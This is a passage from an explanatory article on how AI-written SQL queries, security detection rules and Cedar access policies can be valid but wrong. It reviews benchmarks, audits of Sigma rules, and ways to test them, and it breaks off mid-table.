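
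1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model reads the database schema and the company's documentation and writes a set of views. A view is a stored query that people can use like a table, so it can contain the joins that later questions will need.
2. When a question arrives, a search selects one view and the columns in it that seem relevant.
3. A language model fills in a short form, which the paper calls an intermediate representation. The form has fields for the measure, filters, time range, sorting and so on.
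4. A compiler, an ordinary program with fixed rules, turns the form into SQL. The same form always produces the same query.

For example, someone asks for the weekly average of daily active users (DAU) in Beijing over the past month, sorted by date, first five rows only. The form would contain roughly this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Measure | DAU |
| Average | weekly |
| Filter | city = "Beijing" |
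| Range | past month |
| Order | date, ascending |
| Limit | 5 |

Baidu's video data has no column for daily active users, only the ID of the logged-in user on each record. A model that writes the SQL itself might leave out DISTINCT and count one person many times. Baidu's experts therefore add a "virtual column" called DAU to the view, with a rule that counts each user ID once. The model only has to select DAU, and the compiler applies the rule every time.

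#### Results at Baidu

CoeusBI is far ahead of the other systems on company data but slightly behind the best of them on the public benchmark.

| Test | CoeusBI | Best other system tested |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD development set | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| 171 single questions from Baidu | 86.5% | 59.1% |
| 144 questions in conversations at Baidu | 83.3% | 56.9% |

Scoring on the Baidu questions was lenient. Three database administrators reviewed all the answers that didn't match the reference, and only those, so the review could only raise a score. Two votes were enough to count an answer as correct. CoeusBI uses Baidu's internal knowledge of its terms, which probably explains part of its lead over systems designed for public benchmarks.

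In production, the system handles 95.3 per cent of queries from start to finish. The rest fail, some because of technical faults and others because the form can't express them, as with moving averages and questions that need more than one view. Users whose queries fail have to wait for an expert to write them, but they know they have no answer. The 95.3 per cent includes every query that ran, whether or not it was right, and the lower accuracy on the test questions suggests that some were wrong.

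Lian and colleagues also gave 25 analysts access to CoeusBI for three weeks while another 25 kept their old tools. The CoeusBI group completed queries in 55.7 per cent less time on average. The researchers didn't report how many wrong answers either group accepted.

#### Errors in the definitions

A mistake in a shared definition affects every query that uses it. If a view joined the shop's orders to its payments row by row, as in the earlier revenue example, every sum of order amounts from that view would be too high, and a compiler with fixed rules would reproduce the error each time.

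In CoeusBI, a language model writes the views, so they can contain the same kinds of mistakes as other generated SQL. They may be no worse than views written by people. On one small BIRD database, three analysts needed about eight hours to write views, while a model took two minutes. An older SQL-writing system then answered 80.4 per cent of questions correctly with the model's views and 78.1 per cent with the analysts'. But Baidu improves its views mainly by studying queries that failed, and a query doesn't fail when a view gives it a plausible but wrong total.

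The system can also choose the wrong definition. Lian and colleagues describe how it can mistake a new question for a follow-up and reuse the previous view. If that view has a column with the right name but a different meaning, the query runs and returns a wrong answer. CoeusBI displays the measures and filters it has chosen so that users can notice the mistake. This short display is easier to check than SQL, but two columns with the same name would look the same in it.

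Definitions also settle only the choices somebody foresaw. Xu and colleagues note that a semantic layer usually fixes a measure's formula and what it counts, but not whether a top-five list should include ties.

#### Templates for recurring questions

Companies often ask the same question with only a name or date changed, so they can reuse the rest of the query. Usually, similar questions and their correct queries are put in the model's prompt, but the model may still change more than it should. In an example about Californian schools from *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi, 2025), the earlier query filtered on the number of pupils who get free or reduced-price meals. The new question needed only a different county and different limits, but the model filtered on total enrolment instead.

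The TeCoD system removes the names, numbers and dates from experts' queries and stores the rest as templates. A separate model checks whether a new question fits a template. If it does, TeCoD uses template-constrained decoding. As the language model generates the query, the software blocks any text that would depart from the template, so the model can fill in only the blanks. If no template fits, the language model writes the query as usual.

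On recurring BIRD questions that fit a template, accuracy rose from about 60 per cent with examples in the prompt to almost 90 per cent with templates. The system correctly decided whether to use a template, and which one, 91 per cent of the time. If it misses a suitable template, it only falls back on the ordinary method, but if it chooses the wrong one, the query is certain to be wrong and nothing in the result reveals the error.

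Templates also preserve mistakes in the original queries. Another example in the paper is a question about the goals scored by the footballer Eric Djemba-Djemba. The stored query adds up the *home* team's goals in matches where he was listed as the *away* team's ninth player. Asked the same about Aaron Lennon, the model wrote a query that looked for him in the home team instead, which Jivani and colleagues list as an error. Neither query counts a player's own goals, but a template would repeat the first query's mistake for every player.

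## AI-written detection rules tested on recorded attacks

A security team can't define an intruder's actions in advance the way a company can define "active user". It learns about new attacks largely from threat reports, in which security companies describe intrusions they have investigated, and it turns each description into a detection rule. One advantage over translating database questions is that researchers can re-enact the attack, record the logs and check which records the rule matches.

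### From a threat report to a rule

One of the reports that Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Texts to Rules*, work with describes an intruder who removed part of Windows Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows. The intruder used PowerShell, a Windows program for running typed commands, with the command `Uninstall-WindowsFeature` and the name of a Defender component. To write a rule from this, somebody has to decide which log would hold a trace of the command, which fields to test, and which parts of the command an intruder couldn't easily change. A first attempt in Sigma might look like this constructed example:

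```yaml
logsource:
  category: process_creation
  product: windows
detection:
  program:
    Image|endswith: '\powershell.exe'
  command:
    CommandLine|contains: 'Uninstall-WindowsFeature'
  target:
    CommandLine|contains: 'Windows-Defender'
  condition: program and command and target
```

The rule matches a record in the log of newly started programs if all three conditions hold. It catches the command in the report, but its meaning can be wrong in several ways.

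| Problem | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | The intruder types `Remove-WindowsFeature`, which does the same thing | No alert |
| Wrong log source | The intruder types the command into an open PowerShell window, so no new program starts | No alert |
| Wrong field | The rule tests `ParentImage`, the program that started PowerShell, instead of `Image` | No alert |
| Too broad | The rule leaves out the condition on "Windows-Defender" | An alert whenever an administrator removes any Windows feature this way |

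The rule is valid in every case, and only the last problem produces alerts that somebody might complain about.

Cai and colleagues' system, SIGMERGE, includes both command names in its rule for this report. It first looks up the attack technique in public catalogues and writes a description of the intruder's goal, because a rule that only copies the reported command misses other ways to achieve that goal.

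### Microsoft's benchmark

*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can go from reading a threat report to submitting a working detection rule. The Microsoft researchers re-enacted attacks from 37 public threat reports and detection references on Linux computers, on Azure (Microsoft's cloud) and on Azure's version of Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. The logs cover one to three days and mix the attacks with harmless activity.

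The main version has 50 tasks, each with a short description of the behaviour to detect. The agent can search the reports, explore 12 sources of log data and try out queries. It then submits a Sigma rule and a KQL query, and the benchmark scores its work in five parts.

| Part of the score | Weight | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a relevant threat report | 12.5% | A language model judges |
| Naming the attack techniques | 7.5% | Overlap with a reference list |
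| Finding the right log tables | 10% | Overlap with a reference list |
| Running at least two successful queries | 5% | Yes or no |
| Detection quality | 65% | F1 for the KQL results; a language model judges the Sigma rule |

F1 combines precision (P), the share of the returned records that belong to the attack, and recall (R), the share of the attack's records that the query returns. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so a low value for either pulls the score down. The benchmark identifies attack records by matching text patterns in particular fields, such as the program's name. Judging from the scores of one published example, the KQL query counts for roughly three-quarters of the detection part.

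The researchers tested 16 configurations of models released by early 2026, including some models at several levels of reasoning effort. These are six of the results:

| Model | Total score (out of 1) | Detection part (out of 0.65) | Detection part as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.637 | 0.372 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.337 | 52% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 0.572 | 0.337 | 52% |
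| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 0.572 | 0.346 | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.419 | 0.225 | 35% |
| o4-mini | 0.360 | 0.193 | 30% |

The average total across all 16 configurations was 0.585 on Linux, 0.517 on Kubernetes and 0.282 on the Azure cloud. The attacks also differ in difficulty between platforms. Many of the Linux attacks consist of a single step that leaves a plain trace in one log, while all eight Azure attacks have several steps and require the agent to connect records from different logs.

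#### Why the total is not an error rate

The score of 0.637 is an average of very uneven results, so it doesn't mean that 64 per cent of the rules work and the other 36 per cent fail silently. When the researchers ran Opus 4.6 three times on 25 of the tasks, its scores ranged from 0 to 0.94.

More than a third of the total score also comes from steps that don't affect what the finished rule detects. In one experiment, the researchers removed the agent's tools for reading threat reports, and Opus 4.5's total score fell from 0.612 to 0.462. Its detection quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.06, which accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.15 drop. Most of the rest was points for finding a report, which the agent could no longer earn.

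F1 alone doesn't separate visible errors from silent ones. If a query returns every attack record and an equal number of harmless ones, its F1 is 0.67. A query that returns half the attack records and nothing else also scores 0.67. An analyst can see the first query's false alarms, but the second query looks perfect to anyone who sees only its alerts. Chakraborty and colleagues say precision and recall are computed over the returned rows, so it is unclear how the benchmark counts attack records that a query misses.

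The published example shows another risk, which is that a model can answer the same request with two rules that match different commands. The task was to detect commands passed to `at`, a Linux program that runs them later. The KQL query that Opus 4.6 wrote matches every use of `at`, but its Sigma rule matches only if the command line also contains one of three strings. The query got an F1 of 0.35, and the judge gave the Sigma rule 0.61. A team that tested the query and then deployed the Sigma rule would be using an untested rule.

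### Counting the attacks that rules miss

Some evaluations leave missed attacks out altogether. Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, tested ADÉ, an AI agent that writes rules for detecting malicious email at the company Sublime Security. They hid one of the company's human-written rules from the agent, gave it a single email that the hidden rule would catch, and had it write its own rule. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails and scored each one with this formula:

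Score = ½ × (malicious emails flagged ÷ all emails flagged + malicious emails that no other rule flagged ÷ all emails flagged)

The first fraction is precision. The second is higher for a rule that adds something to the existing collection. Neither fraction counts missed emails. Bertiger and colleagues explain that security teams rarely know what they have missed, and that they themselves had not specified what ADÉ's rules should catch.

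| Target of the rule | ADÉ: caught | ADÉ: false alarms | ADÉ: score | Human: caught | Human: false alarms | Human: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake voicemail notice | 6 | 0 | 0.917 | 304 | 40 | 0.826 |
| Scam phone number in a PDF | 31 | 0 | 0.871 | 756 | 9 | 0.982 |
| Fraud with a mismatched reply address | 35 | 0 | 0.557 | 1,557 | 1 | 0.754 |
| Fake message from Coinbase | 116 | 16 | 0.723 | 33 | 2 | 0.914 |
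| All 11 rules (sum, or average score) | 740 | 16 | 0.83 | 3,345 | 66 | 0.86 |

ADÉ's rules scored almost as high on average as the human rules, although they caught less than a quarter as many malicious emails. On fake voicemail notices, ADÉ's rule scored higher than the human rule even though it caught six emails and the human rule caught 304. ADÉ's rule therefore missed at least 298 of the emails that the human rule caught.

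The comparison disadvantages ADÉ, which worked from one email, while the human rule writers could draw on a large collection. Bertiger and colleagues acknowledge this and report that ADÉ's rules are narrower. But a team that chose rules by this score could replace a broad rule with a narrow one and consider it an improvement.

#### Recall on re-enacted attacks

When researchers stage the attacks themselves, they know which records a rule should match and can count the ones it misses. For *RulePilot*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) carried out 61 simulated attacks on a Windows computer and collected 229,968 log records. Their agent, built on GPT-4o, writes rules for Splunk, a widely used security product. It plans the rule in a simplified notation, checks the syntax, runs the rule in Splunk and revises it if the results look wrong. Each rule takes about 78 seconds and costs six cents.

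| Intruder's aim | RulePilot: precision | RulePilot: recall | GPT-4o alone: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords and other credentials | 100% | 45% | 26% |
| Moving to other computers | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Running malicious code | 100% | 75% | 42% |
| Keeping access to the computer | 100% | 82% | 71% |
| Exploring the system | 67% | 44% | 10% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 60% | 21% | 0% |

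For stolen credentials, every record that RulePilot's rules returned belonged to an attack, so an analyst would see only correct alerts, but the rules missed 55 per cent of the attack records. The share of attacks missed may be smaller, because one attack can leave many records and a single match may be enough to raise an alert. Precision and recall were both perfect on four of the 13 aims in the full test.

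RulePilot got feedback by running draft rules on real log data. If the researchers tested it on the same logs, it would probably do worse on attacks it had not seen.

Wang and colleagues traced many of the failures to the descriptions. One explained how malware starts a legitimate program in a suspended state and inserts its own code, but not what this would look like in a log. The agent had to guess, and feedback from Splunk helped only partly.

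Cai and colleagues ran a similar test with ten threat reports. All ten of SIGMERGE's rules were valid. The researchers could run the commands from nine of the reports, and the rules detected eight of those nine attacks. On a larger set of commands, the rules missed 24 of 200 malicious ones (12 per cent) and flagged 43 of 600 harmless ones (7 per cent).

That false alarm rate would be far too high for ordinary use. If one command in 10,000 were malicious, the rules would raise about 800 false alarms for each real detection. The rate might be lower in practice if the harmless test commands resembled attacks more than everyday commands do. The maintainers of the official Sigma collection have accepted four of SIGMERGE's rules, so at least some of its output passes expert review.

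### Rules that follow a company's policy

A rule can also depend on what a particular organisation considers serious. In *Context-Aware SIEM Rule Generation with LLMs*, Schafhauzer, Kapelinski and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a short description of an imaginary organisation and asked it to write rules for Wazuh, an open-source monitoring system. The rules had to set the severity of events such as remote logins. The researchers labelled 1,000 real log events from two university servers according to the same description and compared the rules' results with those labels.

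Adding Claude's rules to Wazuh's built-in rules lowered the share of events given the right severity from 63.3 to 58.9 per cent. Of the events rated "high", 92 per cent were rated correctly under the built-in rules alone, compared with 20 per cent once Claude's rules were added.

Most of the damage came from 45 events that Claude's rules raised from medium to high. The description ranked a login's location as the strongest signal, but it also gave actual impact more weight than failed attempts. These principles conflict when a login from outside the organisation's approved network fails. Claude prioritised location, and most of its rules for outside addresses assigned high or critical severity whether or not the login succeeded. Ambiguous database questions present the same difficulty. A second run with the same prompt produced identical classifications, so repeating the request would not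 have exposed the problem.

These errors cause extra work, but an analyst can see them. The test is less informative about missed attacks. The sample contained no successful login from another country, which the policy treats as critical, so the researchers couldn't check whether the rules would detect one.

### Converting rules between products

A company that changes its security software has to translate its existing rules, and a literal translation can change their meaning. For example, the `==` operator in KQL is case-sensitive, but an ordinary Splunk search for a field's value is not. Windows ignores case in program names, so a rule converted from Splunk to KQL that uses `==` to look for "powershell.exe" could miss "PowerShell.exe".

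Wang and colleagues tested RulePilot by having it convert 30 KQL rules to Splunk. The rules came from a partner company that already had Splunk versions. RulePilot splits a rule into steps, identifies the purpose of each, and looks up the corresponding operation in a database of Microsoft's migration advice. The researchers ran each converted rule in Splunk and compared its results with those of the existing version.

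| Type of rule | Number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and other summaries | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Lists of grouped values | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Joins across several log sources | 10 | 92.6% | 91.3% |

The join rules lost some of the logic that connects events from different sources, so their results differed slightly from the originals.

Like execution accuracy, the perfect scores depend on a single set of data. If every program name in those logs was capitalized the same way, a difference in how the rules treat capital letters would not show up. The experiment also tested only conversion from KQL to Splunk.

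### Valid rules and models as judges

Running rules on staged attacks takes time and equipment, so many evaluations use less demanding tests. One is to check whether a program can convert a Sigma rule into a product's query language, which shows only that the rule is valid. For *LLMCloudHunter*, an earlier system that writes rules from reports on cloud attacks, 99.18 per cent of the rules passed this test.

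In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) show that a rule's validity is a poor guide to its meaning. They trained two small models on rules from SigmaHQ, then compared them with six general models on 188 held-out rules. A program checked each rule's structure and whether its fields suited the log source. A language model, gpt-oss:20b, judged what the rule would detect. All scores are out of 10.

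| Model | Syntax | Fields | Detection logic | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-Hunter (Mistral version) | 9.29 | 7.73 | 8.04 | 7.95 |
| gpt-oss:20b | 9.08 | 7.76 | 7.83 | 7.45 |
| Llama 4 | 9.09 | 6.54 | 6.98 | 6.96 |
| Phi-4 | 7.89 | 6.07 | 6.20 | 6.28 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 7.64 | 1.07 | 3.83 | 4.69 |

Phi-4 and Gemma 3 are close on syntax but far apart on detection logic. Two individual rules can differ just as widely in logic when their syntax is equally good. One task was to detect the program curl being used to read local files through an address that starts with `file:///`. Sigma-Hunter's rule required both curl and that text. The rule from gpt-oss:20b required only the text, so it would also match other programs that open local files this way. Both rules scored 10 for syntax and 10 for fields, but Sigma-Hunter's rule scored 10 for selectivity and the gpt-oss:20b rule scored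 4.

This task was easier than starting from a threat report because the prompts included the log source, field names and sample values from the reference rule. The scores for meaning are less certain than those for syntax because the researchers didn't run any of the rules on logs and the judge was one of the models being tested, although it did mark down its own curl rule.

#### A second model that requests changes

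A model can also judge a rule while another model is writing it. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSigma, in which one model adapts a similar existing rule to the new attack. A second model scores the draft and suggests corrections, and the two repeat this until the score reaches 8 out of 10 or they have completed five rounds.

With two cloud-hosted models, this step raised the share of valid rules from about 86 per cent to 100 per cent on five reports about one hacking group. Its effect on meaning is less clear. On 20 reports with human-written reference rules, AutoSigma scored 83 per cent on a measure of equivalent detection logic. It wrote an average of 21 rules per report, of which 12 had no counterpart among the references. The 83 per cent is therefore presumably a share of the reference rules, not of all the rules AutoSigma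 wrote.

Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues count those 12 as new discoveries. The 12 may well describe real steps in an attack, but converting them or comparing them with a reference cannot show that they would detect one. The paper also states that the second model is not designed to handle invented content.

#### What a judge looks for

A judge's instructions can put more weight on avoiding false alarms than on catching attacks. In CTI-REALM, the judge is GPT-5-Mini, which gives a quarter of the marks for syntax and three-quarters for how precisely the rule fits its purpose. The published summary of its instructions lists a check for whether specific conditions reduce false alarms, but no matching check for attacks that the rule would miss. A model trained on such a judge's scores could learn to add conditions even when they make the rule too narrow. Chakraborty and colleagues propose using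 their scores for training, though the F1 part of the score might partly offset this effect.

Security researchers checked a sample of GPT-5-Mini's verdicts and found that they agreed with expert opinion. Wang and colleagues also compared their judge with a human expert and measured strong agreement (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). But they counted only whether both preferred the same one of two rules, which could happen even if neither rule worked. The expert had also helped to refine the judge's instructions.

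An example in the RulePilot paper seems to be such a case. The rule should raise an alert when somebody creates a password for an Amazon cloud account and then logs in. GPT-4o's version only counts the two kinds of event, and the experts criticised it for not checking that a login follows the new password. They preferred RulePilot's version, which includes a step to pair the two events if they occur within five minutes.

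Before that step, however, RulePilot's rule puts each type of event in a separate row and keeps only the rows in which `eventName` equals both "CreateLoginProfile" and "ConsoleLogin". No row can meet that condition, so the step that impressed the experts has no events to pair, and the rule as printed can never raise an alert. Some rules that companies already use have the same fault.

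## Detection rules in use that can never fire

In *Schrödinger's Detection* (2026), Rajendran, a threat detection engineer at Meta, describes a Sigma rule that ran in production for nine months without firing. The rule was meant to detect intruders who give themselves extra privileges in Amazon's cloud, AWS. It matched nothing because it tested a field that doesn't exist in CloudTrail, the log of actions in an AWS account. Rajendran presented the case at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec in June 2026.

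### How one wrong field silences a rule

An intruder who has taken over an ordinary AWS user, and can change permissions, may attach Amazon's ready-made policy "AdministratorAccess" to that user. This constructed rule is supposed to detect it:

```yaml
logsource:
  product: aws
  service: cloudtrail
detection:
  action:
    eventSource: 'iam.amazonaws.com'
    eventName: 'AttachUserPolicy'
  policy:
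    requestParameters.policyName: 'AdministratorAccess'
  condition: action and policy
```

For this action, CloudTrail records the policy's full identifier in `requestParameters.policyArn`, and the records have no `requestParameters.policyName` field. A test on a missing field doesn't match, so `policy` is false for every record of this action, and the whole condition is false too.

| Record | `action` | `policy` | Alert | Alert with the right field |
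|---|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator creates a user | false | false | no | no |
| An administrator attaches a read-only policy | true | false | no | no |
| An intruder attaches AdministratorAccess | true | false | no | yes |

The repair is to test whether `requestParameters.policyArn` ends in "/AdministratorAccess".

The same mistake has different effects elsewhere in a rule. If the wrong field is in one of two alternatives joined by "or", the other alternative still produces alerts, so the rule seems to work. If the wrong field is in an exception, the exception never applies, and the resulting false alarms will probably lead somebody to the mistake.

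To an administrator, the dead rule looks just like a working rule for an attack that hasn't happened. Both are switched on, run without errors, and have raised no alerts. In fwd:cloudsec's *Lessons From Building a Cloud Attack Simulation Program* (2026), an engineer at the software company Confluent points out that silence could mean that there were no attacks, or that the rule stopped working three months ago.

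#### Fields that change after the rule is written

A correct Sigma field name can be wrong for the product that runs the rule. Velociraptor's *Detection Engineering* (2024), a guide from the makers of an investigation tool, explains that every logging system has its own field names, so Sigma needs a translation table for each. For example, Sigma's `CommandLine` becomes `process.command_line` in Elastic's format. AWS records can also come in more than one format. CloudTrail puts the name of an action in `eventName`, but Splunk's *ASL AWS Defense Evasion Delete Cloudtrail*, a rule for the Amazon Security Lake format, reads it from `api.operation`.

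These translations also change while rules are in use. According to Sumo Logic's *June 12th, 2026* (2026), a list of updates to a monitoring product, the company stopped filling `device_ip` and `srcDevice_ip` from the same CloudTrail field. It updated more than 40 of its own rules and warned customers that they might need to adjust any of their rules that relied only on `device_ip`. If a customer missed the notice, a rule that worked on 11 June could have stopped working by 13 June without anyone editing it.

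### The audit behind "one in three"

Rajendran's team built a tool called sigma-lens and ran it on more than 2,000 cloud detection rules from SigmaHQ and Elastic, the two largest public collections. One in three rules had "significant quality defects". Examples include fields that don't exist, logic that misses 80 per cent of realistic variants of an attack, and invented fields in AI-written rules.

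The talk's abstract doesn't define a significant defect or give the number of rules with each kind. It mentions a plan to release sigma-lens as open source, but there appears to be no public repository or written method that would provide the definition or the counts. The definition matters because quality checkers for Sigma rules look for many things that don't affect what a rule matches. Tyagi's *sigmalint*, a different tool, has a published list of 22 checks, of which six concern descriptive information about the rule, three concern style, and two look for overlap with existing public rules. In its sample output, a valid rule has nine findings and still scores 95.8.

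Another reason not to treat one in three as the share of dead rules is that the confirmed cases may be far fewer. Conference Intel's *Schrödinger's Detection* (2026), a machine-written review of the talk, mentions only eight verified finds among 3,000 rules, or under 0.3 per cent, alongside an estimate of 20 to 30 per cent for production systems. A machine-written review is weak evidence, and this one doesn't explain what a verified find was.

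The audit covered public rules in general, so its result isn't an error rate for AI-written ones either. It does show that AI-written rules can contain invented fields, and some rule-writing systems have little protection against this. In AutoSigma, by Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues, a second model corrects the first model's drafts and judges whether the field names are correct. The second model could accept a plausible invented name for the same reason the first model wrote it.

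Faulty public rules can also end up in training data. Davaslioglu and Kompella built the training and test examples for Sigma-Hunter from 3,635 SigmaHQ rules. They kept a rule if its file was readable, contained a valid title, log source, detection block and condition, and met a few similar requirements. The constructed AWS rule would pass these checks if it had a title.

### Exceptions that nobody removes

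A rule can also keep producing alerts after it stops detecting some of what it once caught. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied how long such gaps last, using data on 8,234 changes to the logic of 2,355 rules between December 2016 and April 2026. They counted 1,642 additions and 304 removals of exceptions in SigmaHQ.

For each version of a rule, a program counted the tests that exclude records (E), the values listed in those tests (V), and the tests that select records (S). It classed a change as an added exception if

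(ΔE > 0, or ΔE = 0 and ΔV > 0) and ΔS ≤ 0

where Δ is the difference from the previous version. In other words, the exceptions grew and the selection tests did not. The condition on S leaves out changes in which a maintainer extends a rule to a new kind of event and adds an exception to keep the extension usable. In 503 of the 1,642 cases, or 31 per cent, the maintainer only added a value to an existing list, so a comparison of the rule's structure would show no change.

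One of the researchers checked a sample of 120 changes by hand. For 27 of them, the researcher couldn't tell from the text alone whether the rule had become narrower. Of the sampled changes that the program had classed as added exceptions, the researcher could judge 58 and agreed with the program on 48. At that rate, about 1,360 of the 1,642 changes classed this way really are added exceptions. The program also misses some, such as a change that replaces two named programs with an entire folder.

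Maintainers changed the exceptions in 559 of the 2,355 rules. Of those 559, 481 ended up with more exceptions than they started with, 37 with fewer, and 41 with the same number.

#### How long exceptions last

Long and Evans (2026) studied the history of these rules in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*. When maintainers reversed a change, they did so quickly, after a median of 114.5 hours, but this figure excludes changes that have not been reversed.

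Dhananjeyan and Kumaran therefore followed each exception from the day a maintainer added it, whether or not anyone later removed it. They applied the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

| Time since the exception was added | Share still in force |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
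| 3 years | 86.7% |

The true shares may be higher, because the program can mistake the removal of one exception for the removal of another in the same rule.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest an explanation, which they did not test. Analysts review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exception stops the alerts that would lead somebody to reconsider the exception. The timing of removals is consistent with this, since half happened within six months and hardly any after two years. Exceptions also lasted about as long on rules that were the collection's only coverage of an attack technique as on other rules, although the first group had only 71 exceptions.

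One rule in the study raises an alert when a program loads `vss_ps.dll`, a Windows file involved in managing backup copies. Ransomware typically loads it just before encrypting a victim's files. The rule gained 27 exceptions, and 24 are still in force. The other three disappeared only because a maintainer spelled them differently. In October 2022 the maintainers exempted every program in the "Program Files" folders and added a comment in which they asked each organisation to replace the folder with the exact applications it uses. The exemption was still there three and a half years later. If an organisation copies the rule without reading the comment, the rule won't raise an alert when any program in those folders loads the file.

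#### Exceptions that an intruder can use

An intruder without special privileges could exploit 64 per cent of the 5,336 file paths in the exceptions by naming or placing a program to match them. Exploiting another 33 per cent would require permission to write to a protected folder. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran have no evidence that anyone has exploited these exceptions, but they cite a 2024 study in which Uetz and colleagues evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules in a company's network.

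Quality tools can add to the problem. Sigmalint warns against a rule that matches every start of PowerShell, which would be very noisy. The suggested fix excludes PowerShell started from `cmd.exe`, the Windows command prompt, so an intruder who types `powershell` there would raise no alert.

An exception that the maintainer intended can still become a silent error for an organisation that downloads the rule and assumes it matches everything in its description. Readers can't tell from the study which exceptions are mistakes, because that depends on which programs an organisation runs.

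### How the Sigma community reviews rules

In *Credible Threat Detection?*, Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026) of the University of Illinois examined how rules get into the collection. They found that maintainers keep revising rules, especially to reduce false alarms that users report. They saw evidence of informal evaluation, but also contributions from inexperienced people. Rules that had moved between Sigma and commercial products had diverged from their original versions. The researchers also describe anecdotal cases in which community changes to commercial rules could make evasion easier.

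Virkud and colleagues recommend more systematic and automated quality control, and provide a tool that finds duplicate rules. Many existing automatic checks concern a rule's form. For example, the checks SigmaHQ publishes for its own collection test whether a rule has a date and whether its note on false positives starts with a capital letter. Another check looks for wrongly capitalised field names, which can matter as much as wrong names in a case-sensitive product.

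### Comparing AI-written rules with human ones

These studies give a rough human baseline. People have deployed rules that could never fire, and they leave exceptions in place for years without review. A fault in an AI-written rule therefore doesn't show that a person would have done better.

The evidence doesn't show which of the two makes more mistakes. The audit mixes kinds of defect, the study of exceptions measures change rather than error, and the Illinois findings concern the review process. Public collections also differ from the rules a company runs, which usually stay secret because they reveal what the company can't detect. The baseline is also no longer purely human, because the official Sigma collection contains rules from SIGMERGE, the system Cai and colleagues built, and may contain others a model helped write.

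A fair comparison would have people and models write rules for the same attacks, then run all the rules on the same logs. CTI-REALM, by Chakraborty and colleagues, does part of this by running models' KQL queries on recorded attacks.

### Checking the fields

The check that would have caught the nine-month rule most cheaply compares every field in a rule with the fields that the log really contains. The standard Sigma tools confirm that a rule is well formed, but SigmaHQ's *Rule Validation*, part of the manual for the pySigma library, explains how a team can add checks of its own. For the AWS rule, such a check would take these steps:

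1. Read the log source and the names of the fields from the rule.
2. Translate the names into those of the product that will run the rule.
3. Look them up in a list of the fields that occur in records of that particular action.
4. Reject the rule if a field is missing from the list.

The list has to be specific to the action, because CloudTrail uses `requestParameters.policyName` for a different action, `PutUserPolicy`. A check against a single list of all CloudTrail fields would miss the faulty rule. Rajendran's team announced a database of more than 400 validated CloudTrail schemas, which could support action-specific checks.

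Good lists of field names are hard to find. fwd:cloudsec's *Connecting the Cloud-Dots* (2025) describes documentation of cloud logs as poor and presents Cloudots, a research system in which AI agents carry out simulated attacks on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds to learn what the logs contain. A team can also collect field names from its own stored records, but a field that appears only in rare events may be missing from them, and the check would then reject a correct rule that uses it. Even a perfect list of field names doesn't cover values, so a rule that looked for "AdminAccess" in the right field would pass the check and still never fire.

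### Replaying a known attack

A stronger test is to carry out the attack and see whether the alert arrives. For the AWS rule, a script could create a user in a test account, attach AdministratorAccess to it, wait for the alert, and delete the user. The test fails if no alert arrives within a set time. This test would have exposed the nine-month rule on the first day, whether the cause was a wrong field, a wrong value or a faulty translation.

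Threatest, an open-source tool from the monitoring company Datadog, pairs simulated attacks with such checks. The Confluent engineer's team started with Threatest but had to extend it because they used a different monitoring product and needed their own attacks. SCYTHE, which sells attack simulation, offers 140 open-source Sigma rules with automated tests. It says most Sigma rules are tested only once, on sample data, before they go into use. SCYTHE has an interest in saying so, but the Sumo Logic change shows why one test isn't enough. A team has to repeat the attack regularly and after any change to the logs.

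Replaying a stored record takes less work than repeating the attack, but the record must come from a real system. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) describes a program that builds each positive test record from the rule's own first keyword, and the paper acknowledges that a pass then confirms only that the testing software works. A test record built the same way from the faulty AWS rule would contain the invented field, so the rule would pass even though it can never fire. A genuine record can also go out of date if it was stored before field names changed and skips the current translation.

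One successful replay shows that a rule catches one version of an attack. The password-theft rule that exempts `taskhostw.exe` would still pass a test that used any other program. To test an exception, a team has to repeat the attack under a name or from a folder that the exception covers, then decide whether the missing alert is acceptable. Testing thousands of exceptions this way would take too long, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest starting with those that are broad and that an intruder can use without special privileges. That leaves 657 of the 5,336 file paths to examine first.

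## Frontier models writing Cedar access policies

A solver can check a Cedar access policy against every possible request, so researchers can count silent errors without relying on sample data. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues used this method to test how well language models write Cedar policies from English requirements. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid policies for 97.87 per cent of 375 requirements but correct ones for only 33.60 per cent. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid policies for all 375 and correct ones for 30.67 per cent.

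### The payments policy in Cedar

The payments example near the start comes from this study. Finance managers may issue payments only during business hours and only for approved invoices, except that the corporate network lifts the approval condition. In Cedar, the two-rule version that gives too much access looks like this (slightly shortened):

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
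when {
  context.isBusinessHours
  && principal.isFinanceManager
  && resource.invoice.status == "approved"
};

permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when {
  context.onCorporateNetwork
  && principal.isFinanceManager
};
```

The `when` clause lists the conditions for a rule to apply, and `&&` means "and". The second rule has no condition on business hours, so it lets a finance manager in the office pay an unapproved invoice at 11 p.m.

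| Which invoices a finance manager can pay | On the corporate network | Elsewhere |
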